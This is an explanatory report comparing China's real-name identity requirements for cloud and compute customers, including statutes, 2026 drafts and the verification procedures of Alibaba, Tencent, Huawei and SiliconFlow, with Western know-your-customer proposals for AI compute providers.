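# China's real-name registration rules for cloud customers, compared with Western know-your-customer proposals for compute

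## What the Chinese rules require, and which services they cover

Chinese law forbids cloud companies from serving customers who withhold their true identity. In the West, researchers and governments have proposed that companies selling large amounts of computing power should also identify their customers. Whether the Chinese rules already meet or go beyond those proposals depends on who uses the account, who owns the customer, what the computing is for, and who can rely on the records.

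Real-name registration (实名制) is the Chinese requirement that users give a true, checkable identity before receiving a phone, internet or cloud service. They may still post publicly under a nickname or run a website under a brand name, as long as the company providing the service knows who they are.

The Western proposals take the term know-your-customer, or KYC, from banking. A bank under a KYC duty must identify its customers, verify what they tell it and assess the risk they pose. China imposes such a duty on its own banks. The *Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law of the People's Republic of China* (2022), or Anti-Fraud Law, passed by China's legislature, the National People's Congress, contains both this duty and the narrower requirement of real-name registration. Article 15 requires banks to carry out due diligence when they open an account and throughout the relationship, and to identify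 the beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls a company. Article 21 requires internet and cloud companies only to obtain the user's real identity.

These companies sell compute, which means computing capacity and here refers chiefly to the specialised AI chips on which developers train and run their models. Many developers rent the chips through the cloud instead of buying them. Renting raw computing, storage or networking over the internet is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The provider supplies the machines, and the customer installs the software and decides what it does. Chinese statutes use some older terms alongside "cloud services". "Server hosting" means keeping a machine running for a customer in the provider's data centre, and "space rental" means renting out part of a server, typically to hold a website.

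### From telephones to the Cybersecurity Law

The rules began in December 2012, when the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress adopted a decision on protecting information online. One article required service providers to ask for a user's true identity when they connected a website, opened a landline or mobile line, or let the user publish information.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which licenses and supervises telecom, data-centre and cloud businesses, turned the telephone part into detailed rules the next year. From September 2013, phone companies had to inspect each customer's identity document, record the name and number on it, and turn away anyone who refused to show one or used somebody else's. A notice that took effect on 24 May 2016 urged the companies to complete the records of existing subscribers who had never registered, according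 to China Justice Observer, a site on Chinese law. Online identity checks, including those that cloud companies run, now rely partly on registered phone numbers.

In November 2016 the legislature wrote the duty into the Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in June 2017, and extended it to domain names and instant messaging. The identity provision was originally Article 24, and older commentary cites it by that number. The legislature amended the law on 28 October 2025, and the new version came into force on 1 January 2026 (Jin, 2026, *促进人工智能健康发展 新修改的网络安全法本月起施行*). The identity provision is now Article 26, and Article 24 is a product security rule that bars suppliers from installing malicious programs and requires them to act on any flaws they find.

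### Article 26, clause by clause

The wording is worth reading closely because later statutes and drafts copy its formula. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated the amended text as *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026).

The duty falls on "network operators", which the law defines as the owners and managers of networks and the providers of network services. That definition covers nearly all internet businesses. However, the law applies only to networks "within" the People's Republic, and CSET's translators note that the Chinese word means the mainland, excluding Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. As written, then, Article 26 does not apply to servers in Singapore or Hong Kong that a Chinese cloud company rents out.

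An operator must ask users for their identity when it handles their network access, registers a domain name for them, connects a landline or mobile phone, or provides "services such as information publication or instant messaging".

The operator must ask for identity information when it makes an agreement with the user or confirms that it will provide the service. Article 26 does not require the operator to ask again later, so a customer who gave a true name in 2018 has met the requirement.

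The law requires operators to ask users for "true identity information", but it neither defines the phrase nor prescribes a way to test the information. Article 64, the penalty clause, punishes operators that fail to ask, and separately punishes those that serve users who "do not provide true identity information". A user who gives a false name has not provided true information, so an operator that accepts names without checking them risks a penalty. The law therefore implies a duty to verify but sets no standard for how much verification is enough.

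Under the last sentence of the first paragraph, an operator "shall not provide the relevant services" to a user who does not give their true identity. The rule makes no exception for small customers and gives operators no discretion to accept low-risk customers anonymously. A second paragraph commits the state to a "trusted online identity strategy" and to mutual recognition between electronic identity systems, which has since led to a national identity service.

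The Cybersecurity Law's list does not mention cloud services, so the law's text alone requires cloud customers to give their names only on a stretched reading. A lawyer could argue that a cloud provider handles "network access", since a rented server normally comes with a network connection, or that cloud services fit in the last group, which the words "such as" leave open. But renting out computing power is neither publishing nor messaging, and a customer who rents chips to train a model may publish nothing.

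### How the Anti-Fraud Law brought in the cloud

The legislature removed the doubt in 2022 with the Anti-Fraud Law, which it adopted on 2 September and which took effect on 1 December. Article 21 repeats the Cybersecurity Law's requirement almost word for word, but applies it to a much longer list of services. Providers must ask customers for real identity information when signing the agreement or confirming the service, and must refuse those who do not provide it. The first item on the list is internet access, and the second is proxy services and other tools that convert network addresses. The third reads "Internet domain name registration, server hosting, space rental, cloud services, or content distribution services". The fourth covers public-facing services, including software distribution, messaging, online trade, games, live-streaming and advertising.

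Item 3 of Article 21, rather than the better-known Cybersecurity Law, is therefore the firm legal basis for saying that China requires cloud companies to identify their customers. It covers every user, suspect or not, and has no size threshold. A provider has to ask the same thing of a student who rents one small virtual server and a company that rents several thousand AI chips.

That uniformity follows from the law's purpose, which is to fight fraud. Article 2 defines telecom and online fraud as the taking of property by remote, non-contact means, and the statute as a whole is meant to deny swindlers the phone cards, bank accounts and servers they use. A fraudster's website needs very little computing power, so legislators had no reason to single out customers who use a lot of it. They were not writing about AI, but their list covers the rental of AI chips because the term "cloud services"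 is broad.

Under Article 21 of the statute, internet companies must "require their users to provide" their real identity, which is weaker than the wording for some other businesses. Article 23 requires a company that packages or distributes mobile apps to "register and verify" the developer's real identity, and Article 12 requires a business that resells equipment containing data cards to "verify and register" its buyers. Article 22 requires internet companies to reverify accounts only when they are abnormal and the companies' monitoring has linked them to suspected fraud. The companies may also restrict or suspend those accounts. The checks that large cloud companies carry out at sign-up are stricter than the wording of Article 21. That article also does not specify whether a corporate customer's "real identity" means the company's registration, the person registered as entitled to act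 for it, or its owners.

### The data-centre licence

A company that runs a data centre for customers in China needs a licence from MIIT. The ministry's catalogue of telecom businesses calls this "internet data centre business". The category covers the traditional business of providing rooms, racks and rented machines, as well as "internet resource collaboration", which is roughly cloud services. In January 2025 MIIT issued guidance on how these businesses should protect their customers' data, *互联网数据中心客户数据安全保护实施指引*, which divides the category by what the customer gets. Hosting means rooms, racks, equipment and maintenance. Storage means keeping data and giving access to it. Computing means cleaning, integrating, analysing and displaying data, as well as model training and compute scheduling (assigning jobs to available machines).

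The identity requirement in Article 21 of the Anti-Fraud Law applies to "telecommunications business operators and Internet service providers". If a firm that rents out AI chips is doing data-centre business as MIIT defines it, the firm counts as a telecom operator under its licence and Article 21 applies, even though a layman would not call its work telecoms.

The guidance sets no identity check of its own. It mostly protects customers from their provider. Operators may not collect, use or delete a customer's data without permission, must keep customers' data separate, and must have a plan for leaks. The item on "customer management" covers warning government bodies and other important customers about risks and offering each class of customer suitable protection. The guidance mentions "dynamic verification" of accounts in the context of controls on who handles customers' data. It also calls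 for compute providers to watch for abnormal use, which concerns what the compute is used for rather than who the customer is.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) also regulates some cloud customers through the ICP filing, the registration required for websites hosted in mainland China. Its *非经营性互联网信息服务备案管理办法* (2005, revised 2024) requires anyone who runs a non-commercial site to file online with the provincial communications authority before operating it. The requirement applies to websites rather than rented machines, so a customer who rents a thousand chips, trains a model and downloads the result has nothing to file. For that customer, neither the data-centre guidance nor the filing adds anything to the statutory duty in Article 21.

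### What a breach costs

Both statutes punish the company that fails to ask, and both also punish the staff responsible.

| | Cybersecurity Law, Article 64 | Anti-Fraud Law, Article 41 |
|---|---|---|
| First response | Order to correct | Order to correct, together with a warning, public criticism or a fine |
| Fine on the company | RMB 50,000 to 500,000, if it refuses to correct or the case is serious | RMB 50,000 to 500,000 in minor cases; RMB 500,000 to 5 million in serious ones |
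| Fine on responsible staff | RMB 10,000 to 100,000 | RMB 10,000 to 200,000 |
| Heaviest sanction | Loss of the business permit or operating licence | Loss of the business permit or business licence |

The maximum fine under the Anti-Fraud Law is RMB 5 million (about $735,000), ten times the maximum of RMB 500,000 (about $74,000) under Article 64, at the exchange rate of RMB 6.8 to the dollar given in CSET's translation. Regulators can also fine a company for a minor first breach under the Anti-Fraud Law, whereas under Article 64 a company that corrects a minor failing when told to is not fined. Only the Anti-Fraud Law names cloud services, so cloud companies face its heavier penalties.

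Even so, RMB 5 million is not much money for a large cloud company. Other fines in the Cybersecurity Law go up to RMB 10 million, for security failures with exceptionally severe consequences such as the loss of a critical system's main functions, but that higher scale does not apply to Article 64. The last row of the table lists the more serious penalties. Both laws allow regulators to suspend a company's business, close its websites or revoke the permits it needs to operate legally, so a company that depends on an MIIT licence for all its revenue has good reason to over-comply.

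### What two drafts of 2026 would add

The statutes in force focus on checking a customer's identity at sign-up, but an account can change hands the next day. The police have noticed this weakness, and two drafts published in 2026 would require companies to check identities again later.

The Ministry of Public Security, which oversees China's police, published the first of them, the draft Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law, on 31 January. The draft has 68 articles, and the ministry took comments until 2 March, according to Lexis China's *MPS Seeks Comments on the Law on the Prevention and Control of Cybercrime* (2026). It is still some way from becoming law. On 16 February 2026, NPC Observer, a site that tracks the Chinese legislature, listed the bill's status as "Planned" on its page *Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law of the People's Republic of China*. The State Council, China's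 cabinet, is to submit the bill, and the page gave no date for a vote. The bill had been a backup item on the legislature's annual plan every year from 2021 to 2025.

Articles 11 and 12 of the draft (NPC Observer's Chinese text, *网络犯罪防治法（征求意见稿）*) put the duty of honesty on the user. Article 11 covers phone cards and bank and payment accounts. Article 12 covers online services such as publishing and messaging, and lists forms of cheating: giving false identity details or a false business licence, borrowing somebody else's phone number, registering accounts in bulk with tools that switch network addresses, or holding large numbers of accounts in other people's names without good reason. Under Article 57, the police could confiscate an offender's gains and impose a fine of up to ten times that amount, or up to RMB 200,000 if the gains are below RMB 20,000. In serious cases, they could also detain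 the offender for up to 15 days. The Anti-Fraud Law already applies the same scale of penalties to people who trade in or lend out accounts.

The main new requirement, in Article 16, is "dynamic identity verification", meaning repeated checks on whoever is using an account after it has been opened. Telecom, financial and internet companies would have to build a standing system for these checks, covering phone cards, bank and payment accounts, and "network accounts". They would have to check more often in places and periods with a lot of cybercrime, as the authorities direct. They would also have to check promptly whenever an account behaves abnormally, and restrict, suspend or end the service if the user fails the check. A user who objects could demand a review and, on passing it, get the service back. By contrast, the existing rule in Article 22 of the Anti-Fraud Law requires a second check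 only when the company's own monitoring finds an abnormal account that it suspects of involvement in fraud, or when the police and the telecom authorities require it to verify every account registered with a phone card that is involved in fraud or suspected of it.

Article 17 would let companies verify identities through the state's online identity service, and regulators could order them to recheck risky accounts through that service or by other means. Article 18 would require companies to limit how many accounts one person or organisation can open. Under Article 60, a company that neglected the checks in Articles 16 and 17 would face the same penalties as under Article 41 of the Anti-Fraud Law, including fines of up to RMB 5 million and possible loss of its licence.

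It is not entirely clear how much of this would bind a cloud company. Article 13, the draft's identity rule for infrastructure, lists network access, domain names, server hosting, space rental and the distribution of content and apps, but again not cloud services. The ministry was aware of the business when it left them out, since it mentions cloud computing and the leasing of compute in Article 19, on aiding crime, and cloud services in Article 39, on monitoring. The Anti-Fraud Law would still cover cloud customers at sign-up in any case. The repeated checks in Article 16 apply to "network accounts", a term the draft doesn't define. An account with a cloud provider fits the ordinary meaning of the words, so Article 16 probably applies to it.

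The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published the second draft, a revision of the country's basic rules for online services, on 3 July 2026. According to MLex's *China proposes unified internet rules covering AI, platforms, content services* (2026), the regulation would grow from 27 articles to 94 and absorb duties now spread over dozens of separate rules. Digital Policy Alert's *Consultation opened on Measures on the Administration of Internet Information Services* records that the same regulator put an earlier version, also with an identity requirement, out for comment on 8 January 2021. The new comment period ended on 2 August 2026, and Iteya, Moriwaki and colleagues (2026) still listed the text among drafts on 27 August in *China Legal Update*, a Japanese law firm's newsletter. They regard its rules on accounts as mostly a restatement of duties already found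 in narrower regulations.

The draft goes further than the statutes by expressly requiring providers to authenticate identity. Article 19 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见的通知* (2026) would require providers to ask for true identity and refuse those who will not give it, as Article 26 of the Cybersecurity Law and Article 21 of the Anti-Fraud Law already do. Providers would also have to verify the identity by means such as the national online identity service, the number of an identity document, or the unified social credit code, the 18-character registration number of every Chinese company and organisation. They would have to record the result and keep it for as long as the service runs, and afterwards as the law requires. Article 20 would forbid anyone to evade the check with a false or borrowed identity, or to help others do so.

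Here too, a cloud company has to work out which of the listed categories it falls under. Article 19 binds providers of internet access, information services, domain names "and other" services. Article 14 describes access providers as the firms that connect online services and must first see their approval numbers, as a company that hosts websites does. Article 15 would also require access providers to check the registration of network addresses and refuse to serve any that are unregistered or registered under a false name. The draft's version of dynamic verification is narrower, because Article 21 addresses only providers of information services. They would have to recheck existing accounts and suspend or close those that do not match their users or have been idle for more than six months. A company that merely rents out machines could therefore have to authenticate its customers once but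 not check them again.

Both drafts refer to the national online identity service, which has operated under formal rules since 15 July 2025. The Ministry of Public Security's *国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法* (2025) provides for a "network number", a string of letters and digits that corresponds to one person's identity without revealing it, and a "network certificate" that carries the number. A user can register with these instead of giving a name and identity number. The service issues them only to natural persons, so a company renting compute under the July draft would instead authenticate itself with its unified social credit code, which identifies the company on the official register but does not reveal its owners to the cloud provider.

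## How a Chinese cloud company checks a customer

The statutes let cloud companies decide how to check a customer's name. In practice, the large ones seldom need to inspect a Chinese individual's identity document themselves. They ask the customer to prove a connection to a record that someone else has already checked, such as a phone subscription or a payment account. For a corporate customer, the record is usually its entry on the official register. The reliability of this method depends on how good the earlier check was and how strong the customer's proof of connection has to be.

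Alibaba Cloud publishes its procedure in enough detail to follow step by step. It runs one site for mainland China and another for international customers.

### An individual opens an account

To create an account on Alibaba Cloud's China site, a customer only needs to enter a mobile phone number, type in the code sent by text message and accept the terms, according to the company's guide *Step 1*. They can also scan a QR code with the payment app Alipay, and Alibaba then uses the phone number attached to that app. One number can open up to six accounts.

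At this point Alibaba has the customer's phone number but not their name. The number can stand in for identity because the phone company had to match it to an identity document before connecting the line. Hu Ling, who teaches law at Peking University, explained in a 2024 interview with the magazine *South Wind Window* (南风窗) that the telecom operator holds the real identity, and other online services rely on it indirectly by checking the number. For a long time this was the main way Chinese users proved who they were online.

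Typing in the code proves that the customer can read messages sent to that number, but not that they are the subscriber. Hu adds that criminals can intercept such codes with fake base stations, devices that imitate phone masts. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Change a business entity or update a company name*, the customer can later replace the number as often as they like.

An unverified customer cannot buy, renew or use most Alibaba Cloud services. The company's *Identity verification overview* cites the Anti-Fraud Law and the Cybersecurity Law as the reason. Its *Individual identity verification* describes two ways for individuals to verify themselves on the website. Both require a personal Alipay account that has already passed Alipay's own identity check.

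Alibaba recommends that customers verify their identity through Alipay authorisation. The customer scans an on-screen QR code with the Alipay app and agrees to share their details, and Alibaba verifies them with the information Alipay supplies. The customer does not have to type in a name or ID number. The check relies on Alipay's records, and passing it proves that the customer controls an Alipay account in that name.

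The other route is a face scan in the Alipay app, which the customer completes after the app accepts their name and ID number. Passing the scan is better evidence of identity because it ties the name to the person holding the phone at that moment. But Alibaba lets the customer choose either route, so an individual can rent machines without showing their face during the cloud sign-up.

The verified account holder is not necessarily the person or firm that pays for the account or holds the internet domains it manages. After verification, the customer may pay from any Alipay account, including a relative's or a company's. Alibaba Cloud also allows one account to manage domains registered to different people or firms.

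Alibaba Cloud discourages businesses from using an individual's account, but its guide to individual verification does not ban it. In the guide, Alibaba "highly recommend[s]" that business users verify as an enterprise, and warns of trouble over staff changes, account handovers and financial disputes. These problems can arise because the account belongs to the person who verified it, so a company could find that a departing employee owns its servers. Individual accounts also get a narrower range of products, and invoices only in a personal name. However, Alibaba's examples of products for enterprises are text messaging and content moderation, not computing power.

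### A company opens an account

A company also registers with a phone number. It then looks itself up by name or unified social credit code, or uploads a photo of its business licence. This establishes that the company exists, but someone must still show that they are acting for it. Alibaba Cloud offers four ways to do this. Two depend on the legal representative, the person registered as entitled to act for the company, who need not be an owner.

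| Method | Records checked | Who checks | Usual time | What a pass proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal representative's face scan | Company name or code; the representative's identity and face | Automated system, through the Alipay app | A few minutes | The registered representative took part |
| Legal representative's Alipay account | Business licence; the identity on that personal account | Alibaba reviewers | 1 to 3 business days | Whoever controls the representative's Alipay account agreed |
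| Corporate Alipay account | Business licence; the company details on that account | Alibaba reviewers | 1 to 3 business days | Whoever controls the company's Alipay account agreed |
| Small deposit into the company's bank account | Business licence; bank account; the employee's identity, through Alipay | Alibaba reviewers, with the bank handling the payment | 1 to 7 business days | An identified employee took part, and the bank account is genuine |

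The face scan is the quickest of the four methods and the only one that requires the legal representative in person. The representative does not have to do anything if the company uses a corporate Alipay account or a bank deposit, but a company using Alipay must still supply the representative's ID number, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Verify your identity using an enterprise Alipay account*. The company name must match the licence exactly, including punctuation, and Alibaba can take up to seven business days to pick up a change in the market regulator's register.

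Alibaba Cloud's *Enterprise element verification*, a product it sells to other businesses, illustrates how such matching can work. The client submits a company's name and code, and can add the legal representative's name and ID number. The system reports whether the details match, do not match or cannot be found, and whether the company is active, suspended or struck off. It does not accept shareholder details.

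The register relies on earlier identity checks. Shanghai's guide to company registration requires the legal representative, shareholders, directors, supervisors and managers of a new limited company to verify their identities in an official app, with a face scan, before they submit the papers. Another Shanghai guide attributes this duty to the national regulations on registering businesses. A cloud company that matches a customer against the register therefore relies on the registry's checks, much as it relies on the phone company's when it sends a code. It uses only some of those checks, because the registry has also checked the shareholders it lists, and the cloud company does not ask about them.

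After sign-up, Alibaba Cloud identifies a company by its code. If a company changes its name but keeps its code, it only has to upload the new licence. If it appoints a new legal representative, Alibaba Cloud automatically copies the change from the national register. Only a change of code counts as a change of customer. The old company then normally has to prove its identity again, for instance through a face scan of its legal representative, before the new company goes through verification from the start. The new company takes over the account and everything in it, and the login name, password and phone number stay the same until somebody changes them.

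The procedure involves shareholders only if the old company has already been deregistered and nobody prepared the papers beforehand. Holders of more than two-thirds of its shares must then sign and fingerprint a document disposing of the account, because Alibaba needs to know who is entitled to give the assets away.

### Tencent, Huawei and a specialist in AI computing

Alibaba's main competitors use the same kinds of checks with different apps. Tencent Cloud uses the messaging app WeChat where Alibaba uses Alipay. It asks an individual for a name, ID number, address and industry, and then for a face scan in WeChat. A company uploads its licence and gives the name, ID number and phone number of a contact person, and then its legal representative completes a face scan, according to Tencent Cloud's *Authenticate through corporate legal person's Face Recognition*. Tencent therefore holds the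 names of two people connected with the company, while Alibaba's fastest method yields one.

Huawei Cloud makes the most direct use of the link between phone numbers and national IDs. One of the three methods it offered companies in its December 2025 guide requires no face scan or upload. The company enters its full name, the legal representative's name and ID number, and a mobile number registered under that ID. An outside service checks that these details match and returns a result immediately. A match is weaker evidence than a face scan that the representative knows about the account, since an assistant with the representative's phone could probably pass the check.

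Companies can instead receive a random sum between RMB 0.01 and 0.99 in their bank account and report the exact amount to Huawei, or submit documents. Someone other than the legal representative can submit the documents, but needs a letter of authorisation with the company's physical seal, because Huawei rejects electronic seals. Individuals with a mainland ID can use a face scan or a bank card. To use a card, they confirm a code sent to the phone number the bank has on file, so this method relies on the bank's check as well as the phone company's.

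SiliconFlow, an AI computing platform, is much smaller than these three but arguably closer to the customers Western proposals are aimed at. Its procedure is still ordinary. Individuals are sent to Alipay for a face scan, while companies can choose between a face scan of their legal representative and a random bank transfer. SiliconFlow accepts mainland ID cards, the travel and residence permits of people from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, and foreigners' permanent residence cards. Anyone else has to contact staff.

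| China site | Individuals | Companies | Accounts per identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud | Alipay authorisation or face scan; usually quick | A few minutes to 7 business days | 6 per person, 10 per company |
| Tencent Cloud | ID details and WeChat face scan | Immediate to 5 working days | 3 per person |
| Huawei Cloud | Face scan or bank card, immediate; other documents, up to 3 working days | Immediate to 3 working days | 3 per person, 6 per company |
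| SiliconFlow | Alipay face scan | Face scan, or a transfer that usually arrives within 10 minutes | No limit given in its guide |

Tencent's limit for individuals comes from Tencent Cloud's *Regarding Personal Authentication*, dated March 2026. Together, the three large companies' limits allow one person twelve verified accounts. Alibaba and Huawei will consider raising theirs on request. The limits help against fraud by making it harder to register accounts in bulk, but they don't stop a customer from using a thousand chips on a single account.

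The companies also restrict unverified users differently. Huawei blocks them from making purchases and using existing resources. SiliconFlow only stops them from adding money to their accounts or requesting invoices. They can apparently still use whatever the platform offers free, although nobody could rent much computing power that way.

The three companies differ in how they warn business customers against using individual accounts. SiliconFlow tells corporate users that they "should not" verify as individuals, for account security, and Tencent Cloud warns that a later change of staff may affect who owns the account. Huawei is the least restrictive about purchases, letting customers buy the same kinds of cloud resources whether they have verified as a person or as a company.

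According to its guide, Huawei also does little checking after it first verifies a customer. A company cannot be verified if its licence has expired or it has left the register, but its account is unaffected if the licence expires after verification. A change of legal representative does not require a new check either. Sub-accounts inherit the main account's verified identity, so Huawei does not separately verify the people who use them. For customers who come through certain partner sites, Huawei accepts the partner's result without repeating the check.

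### Foreign customers

A foreigner usually has no Chinese ID number, and a foreign company has no unified social credit code, so cloud companies can't reuse earlier checks to verify them. Instead, the companies ask for documents and have a person review them.

Alibaba's China site turns away companies registered abroad or in Hong Kong, Macao or Taiwan and directs them to the international site. There, the check depends on where the servers are. When a customer picks a mainland region on the purchase page, the system checks whether the account has passed real-name registration, and asks for it if not. An individual uploads both sides of a passport or driver's licence and waits a day or two. If the passport's country doesn't match the account's, the customer adds a visa or work permit from the account's country, or uses a driver's licence issued there.

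Alibaba Cloud's *Enterprise identity verification*, updated in March 2026, requires companies to submit a business certificate issued by the local government in the country where the account is registered. Manual review takes about three business days. The company then states on the form whether it plans to buy resources in mainland China. If it does, it must go through a separate compliance review, but Alibaba doesn't explain in the document what that review covers.

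Tencent and Huawei run similar checks on their international sites. According to Tencent Cloud's *Public Aspects*, from June 2026, verification takes two to four business days and requires a passport, ID card, driver's licence or work permit from the region where the customer registered. One person can verify up to three accounts, and one company up to ten. Huawei Cloud's *Real-Name Authentication Overview* gives a review time of one to three working days. Its *Individual Real-Name Authentication* also requires a photo of the individual holding the document, with face and arms visible and no hat.

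A pass in these cases is weaker evidence of identity than a pass for a Chinese customer. The reviewer sees an image of a document and, at Huawei, a still photo of somebody holding it. The published steps include no live face scan and no query to a foreign company register. A competent forger would have a better chance of passing than under a system that checks a live face and an ID number against Chinese records. However, a human reviewer may notice something odd about a customer whom an automated match would pass.

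Customers can also avoid the check by choosing another region. Alibaba Cloud recommends its Hong Kong region to customers who cannot complete the check but want to reach users on the mainland. Huawei Cloud also requires real-name authentication for services in the Chinese mainland. At Tencent Cloud, an unverified international customer loses access to mainland services, partner status and online invoicing. These policies are consistent with the territorial limit in the Cybersecurity Law. A foreign customer who rents chips from a Chinese company in Hong Kong is therefore outside the real-name procedure, though the company may run other checks on payment.

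Huawei Cloud lets a foreign company buy mainland capacity after verifying on the international site with a certificate from its home country. To offer a public internet service from those servers, such as a website, the company needs an account on the China site and a certificate registered in mainland China, which can be that of a branch or representative office, to meet requirements like the ICP filing. A company that only wants to train a model does not appear to need a mainland certificate.

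Not every provider in China accepts foreign customers on these terms. Two local companies operate Amazon Web Services' Chinese regions, where only mainland Chinese registrants can open accounts. A sales representative helps them complete the registration.

### Proving an identity without handing it over

In every procedure described so far, the cloud company, or an app it relies on, holds the customer's name and ID number. Individuals can instead use a coded "network number" from the national network identity service wherever the law requires a real identity. Six government departments issued the rules for the service (Wang, 2025, *New measure to ensure online safety*, *China Daily*).

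The state's identity service protects users' privacy by limiting what it passes to the company. Under Article 8 of the measures from the Ministry of Public Security and its partners, if a company must verify a user but does not need to keep their identity details, the service may give it only the result. The company then learns that the user is a real, identified person, but only the state holds the name. If the law does require the company to obtain and keep the details, the service can supply the minimum necessary with the user's consent. Once the service has verified a user, Article 7 forbids the company to ask for the same details in plain text, unless the law provides otherwise or the user agrees.

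Hu Ling, speaking about the draft, described the service as one more option alongside the existing ones, and expected it to make the phone number less central. Cloud companies are not required to offer it. The measures encourage "internet platforms" to connect voluntarily, and require those that do to treat users who prefer other methods equally. Alibaba's and SiliconFlow's sign-up guides don't list the network number as an option, and neither does Huawei's December 2025 guide.

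Article 15 accepts a foreigner's permanent residence card but does not name an ordinary foreign passport, so the service would not help most of the foreign individuals who now send Alibaba a scan. The service also does not cover companies. A legal representative could use a network number to prove their own identity, but the company would still need another way to prove that it exists and that the representative has authority to act for it.

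A second scheme, called "distributed digital identity", will cover companies. The Cyberspace Administration of China and ten other bodies published its rules on 27 November 2026, and they take effect on 1 March 2027. The holder gets an identifier and a public and a private cryptographic key. An official body checks the holder's identity, and the system issues the digital identity over a state-run blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter. Other institutions can add signed credentials, which are digital versions of documents such as a licence or diploma. The holder decides which credentials to show, in full or in part, and the recipient uses the blockchain to check that they are genuine and still valid.

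Article 6 of the rules, as issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China, sets out a separate way to verify each kind of identity holder. The police verify individuals, partly through the network identity service. The authorities that manage unified social credit codes verify companies and other organisations. Industrial equipment can also have an identity, through the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The Cyberspace Administration confirms in its published Q&A that the scheme covers companies as well as individuals.

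For a cloud company, such a credential could replace the photo of a business licence and the wait for a reviewer. It would have the same limits as the register it draws on, since under Article 6 the authorities are to verify the company's identity data, and the article does not mention owners. Applying for the credential is voluntary, and the rules do not oblige a cloud company to accept it. The rules name finance, tax, transport, customs, public tenders and the identification of AI agents as fields for its use. They do not name cloud services, although Article 26 encourages platforms in general to let users log in with it.

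In *China* (2026), a statement published on 4 December, the advocacy network Chinese Human Rights Defenders objects that the scheme's identifiers are permanent and that its rules set up no independent oversight. The network argues that encouraging links with tax, transport and digital currency could make it easier for the state to connect a person's money, movements and online activity. It also doubts that a scheme the government promotes so actively will stay meaningfully voluntary. These concerns are mostly about individuals' daily lives. Somebody renting a mainland server has already had to give a name, so for them the scheme would change how many other activities the authorities could connect with that name.

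The scheme may be most useful to foreign companies. Under Article 7, they can apply with identity papers from a notary or law firm in their home country, or with an electronic signature certificate from a Chinese provider. The scheme's public service then verifies the company. If cloud companies choose to accept the credential, a foreign customer could present it instead of sending each provider a scan of its business certificate.

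## What Western proposals would require compute providers to know

The idea of checking who rents AI chips grew out of a gap in American export controls. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the advanced chips needed for large AI models. The restrictions covered the hardware, so Chinese companies could still rent the chips through the cloud, and American providers had no duty to verify who was renting.

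In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government impose such a scheme. Microsoft had already called for something similar, and they took much of the detail from banking. They opposed an outright ban on Chinese customers, which a bill before Congress that July would have come close to imposing. They argued that nobody can recall an exported chip, whereas a provider can see how much each customer uses a rented one and cut off access at any time. A ban would also cost American companies business and push China towards its own suppliers.

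The proposals' other aim, which had little to do with China, was to address the risks of "frontier" models, highly capable general-purpose models that could have dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice design a biological weapon. Training one takes an enormous amount of computing power. A government that knew who was buying that much would know which developers, including American ones, to talk to about safety.

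### Checks that start at a threshold

Egan and Heim's scheme would apply only to customers whose computing reached a set total, so most cloud customers would be unaffected. The total is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs. The type and number of a provider's chips matter at an earlier stage, because they determine whether its service could reach the threshold at all, and a provider with only a few old chips would have no duties under the scheme.

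A provider can estimate a customer's total without looking at the customer's data:

total operations = number of chips × seconds of use × operations per second per chip × share of top speed achieved

A compute provider bills by the chip-hour, so it already knows how many chips a customer uses and for how long, and the chip's specifications give the speed of each chip. For example, 1,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 30 days at full speed, though a real training run would perform fewer.

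Egan and Heim suggested setting the initial threshold at the amount of computing used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two leading models of 2023. GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million to train, so the burden would fall on companies that could afford it. Government and industry would review the threshold regularly. They might lower it if better training methods let developers get the same result with less computing. Better defences against misuse might justify raising it.

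Providers learn a customer's total compute use only as it accumulates, so the proposal would have them track the running total, with warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cut off any customer who reaches it without having been checked. Egan and Heim expected few customers to cross the threshold unexpectedly, because those who want thousands of chips usually have to negotiate with a sales team, and most customers would end up either far below the threshold or well above it. This is plausible, but they based it on reasoning about costs, not on customer records.

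A developer could also split a project among several accounts or providers to keep each part below the threshold. Bank customers split their transactions in the same way when the United States made banks report those above $10,000 in a day. Under the proposed remedy, providers would look for one customer posing as several and exchange information with each other, although American competition law may limit what they can share.

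The proposal acknowledges that its threshold would miss smaller specialised models, including some that raise concerns about chemical or biological weapons, because they need too little computing. It also leaves open how to treat the computing used to run finished models.

### What the 2023 scheme would ask

Above the threshold, a provider would ask customers questions similar to those a bank asks. It would record a company's name, proof of incorporation, registered office, directors, senior managers, and tax number or equivalent. For key staff and every beneficial owner, it would record the full name, any aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address, and the number of a government identity document. Egan and Heim use the US Treasury's definition of a beneficial owner: an individual who exercises "substantial control" over the company, or who owns or controls at least 25% of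 it. The provider would check the answers against domestic and foreign government registers.

The provider would also ask in general terms what the computing is for, and look into anyone the customer sublets it to. Later it would check whether the customer's pattern of use matched the stated purpose. If a customer said it would only run a finished model but appeared to be training a new one, the provider would have reason to ask again.

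Egan and Heim concede that a customer's stated purpose is hard to verify. Cloud companies promise their customers privacy, and some sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for the provider to see the customer's data. Training and running a model can both keep many chips busy, so heavy use alone doesn't show which one the customer is doing. Egan and Heim suggest looking at how the chips are connected and how many hours they run, which the provider knows from the order, but they call for more research on whether this would work.

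Some customers would match a "high-risk" profile set by the government, and the provider would have to report them. The suggested warning signs include:

- a place on a US sanctions list or on the Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods;
- owners, directors or managers with strong links to a country of concern;
- funding from an unclear source;
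- a request for far more computing than the leading models of the day need.

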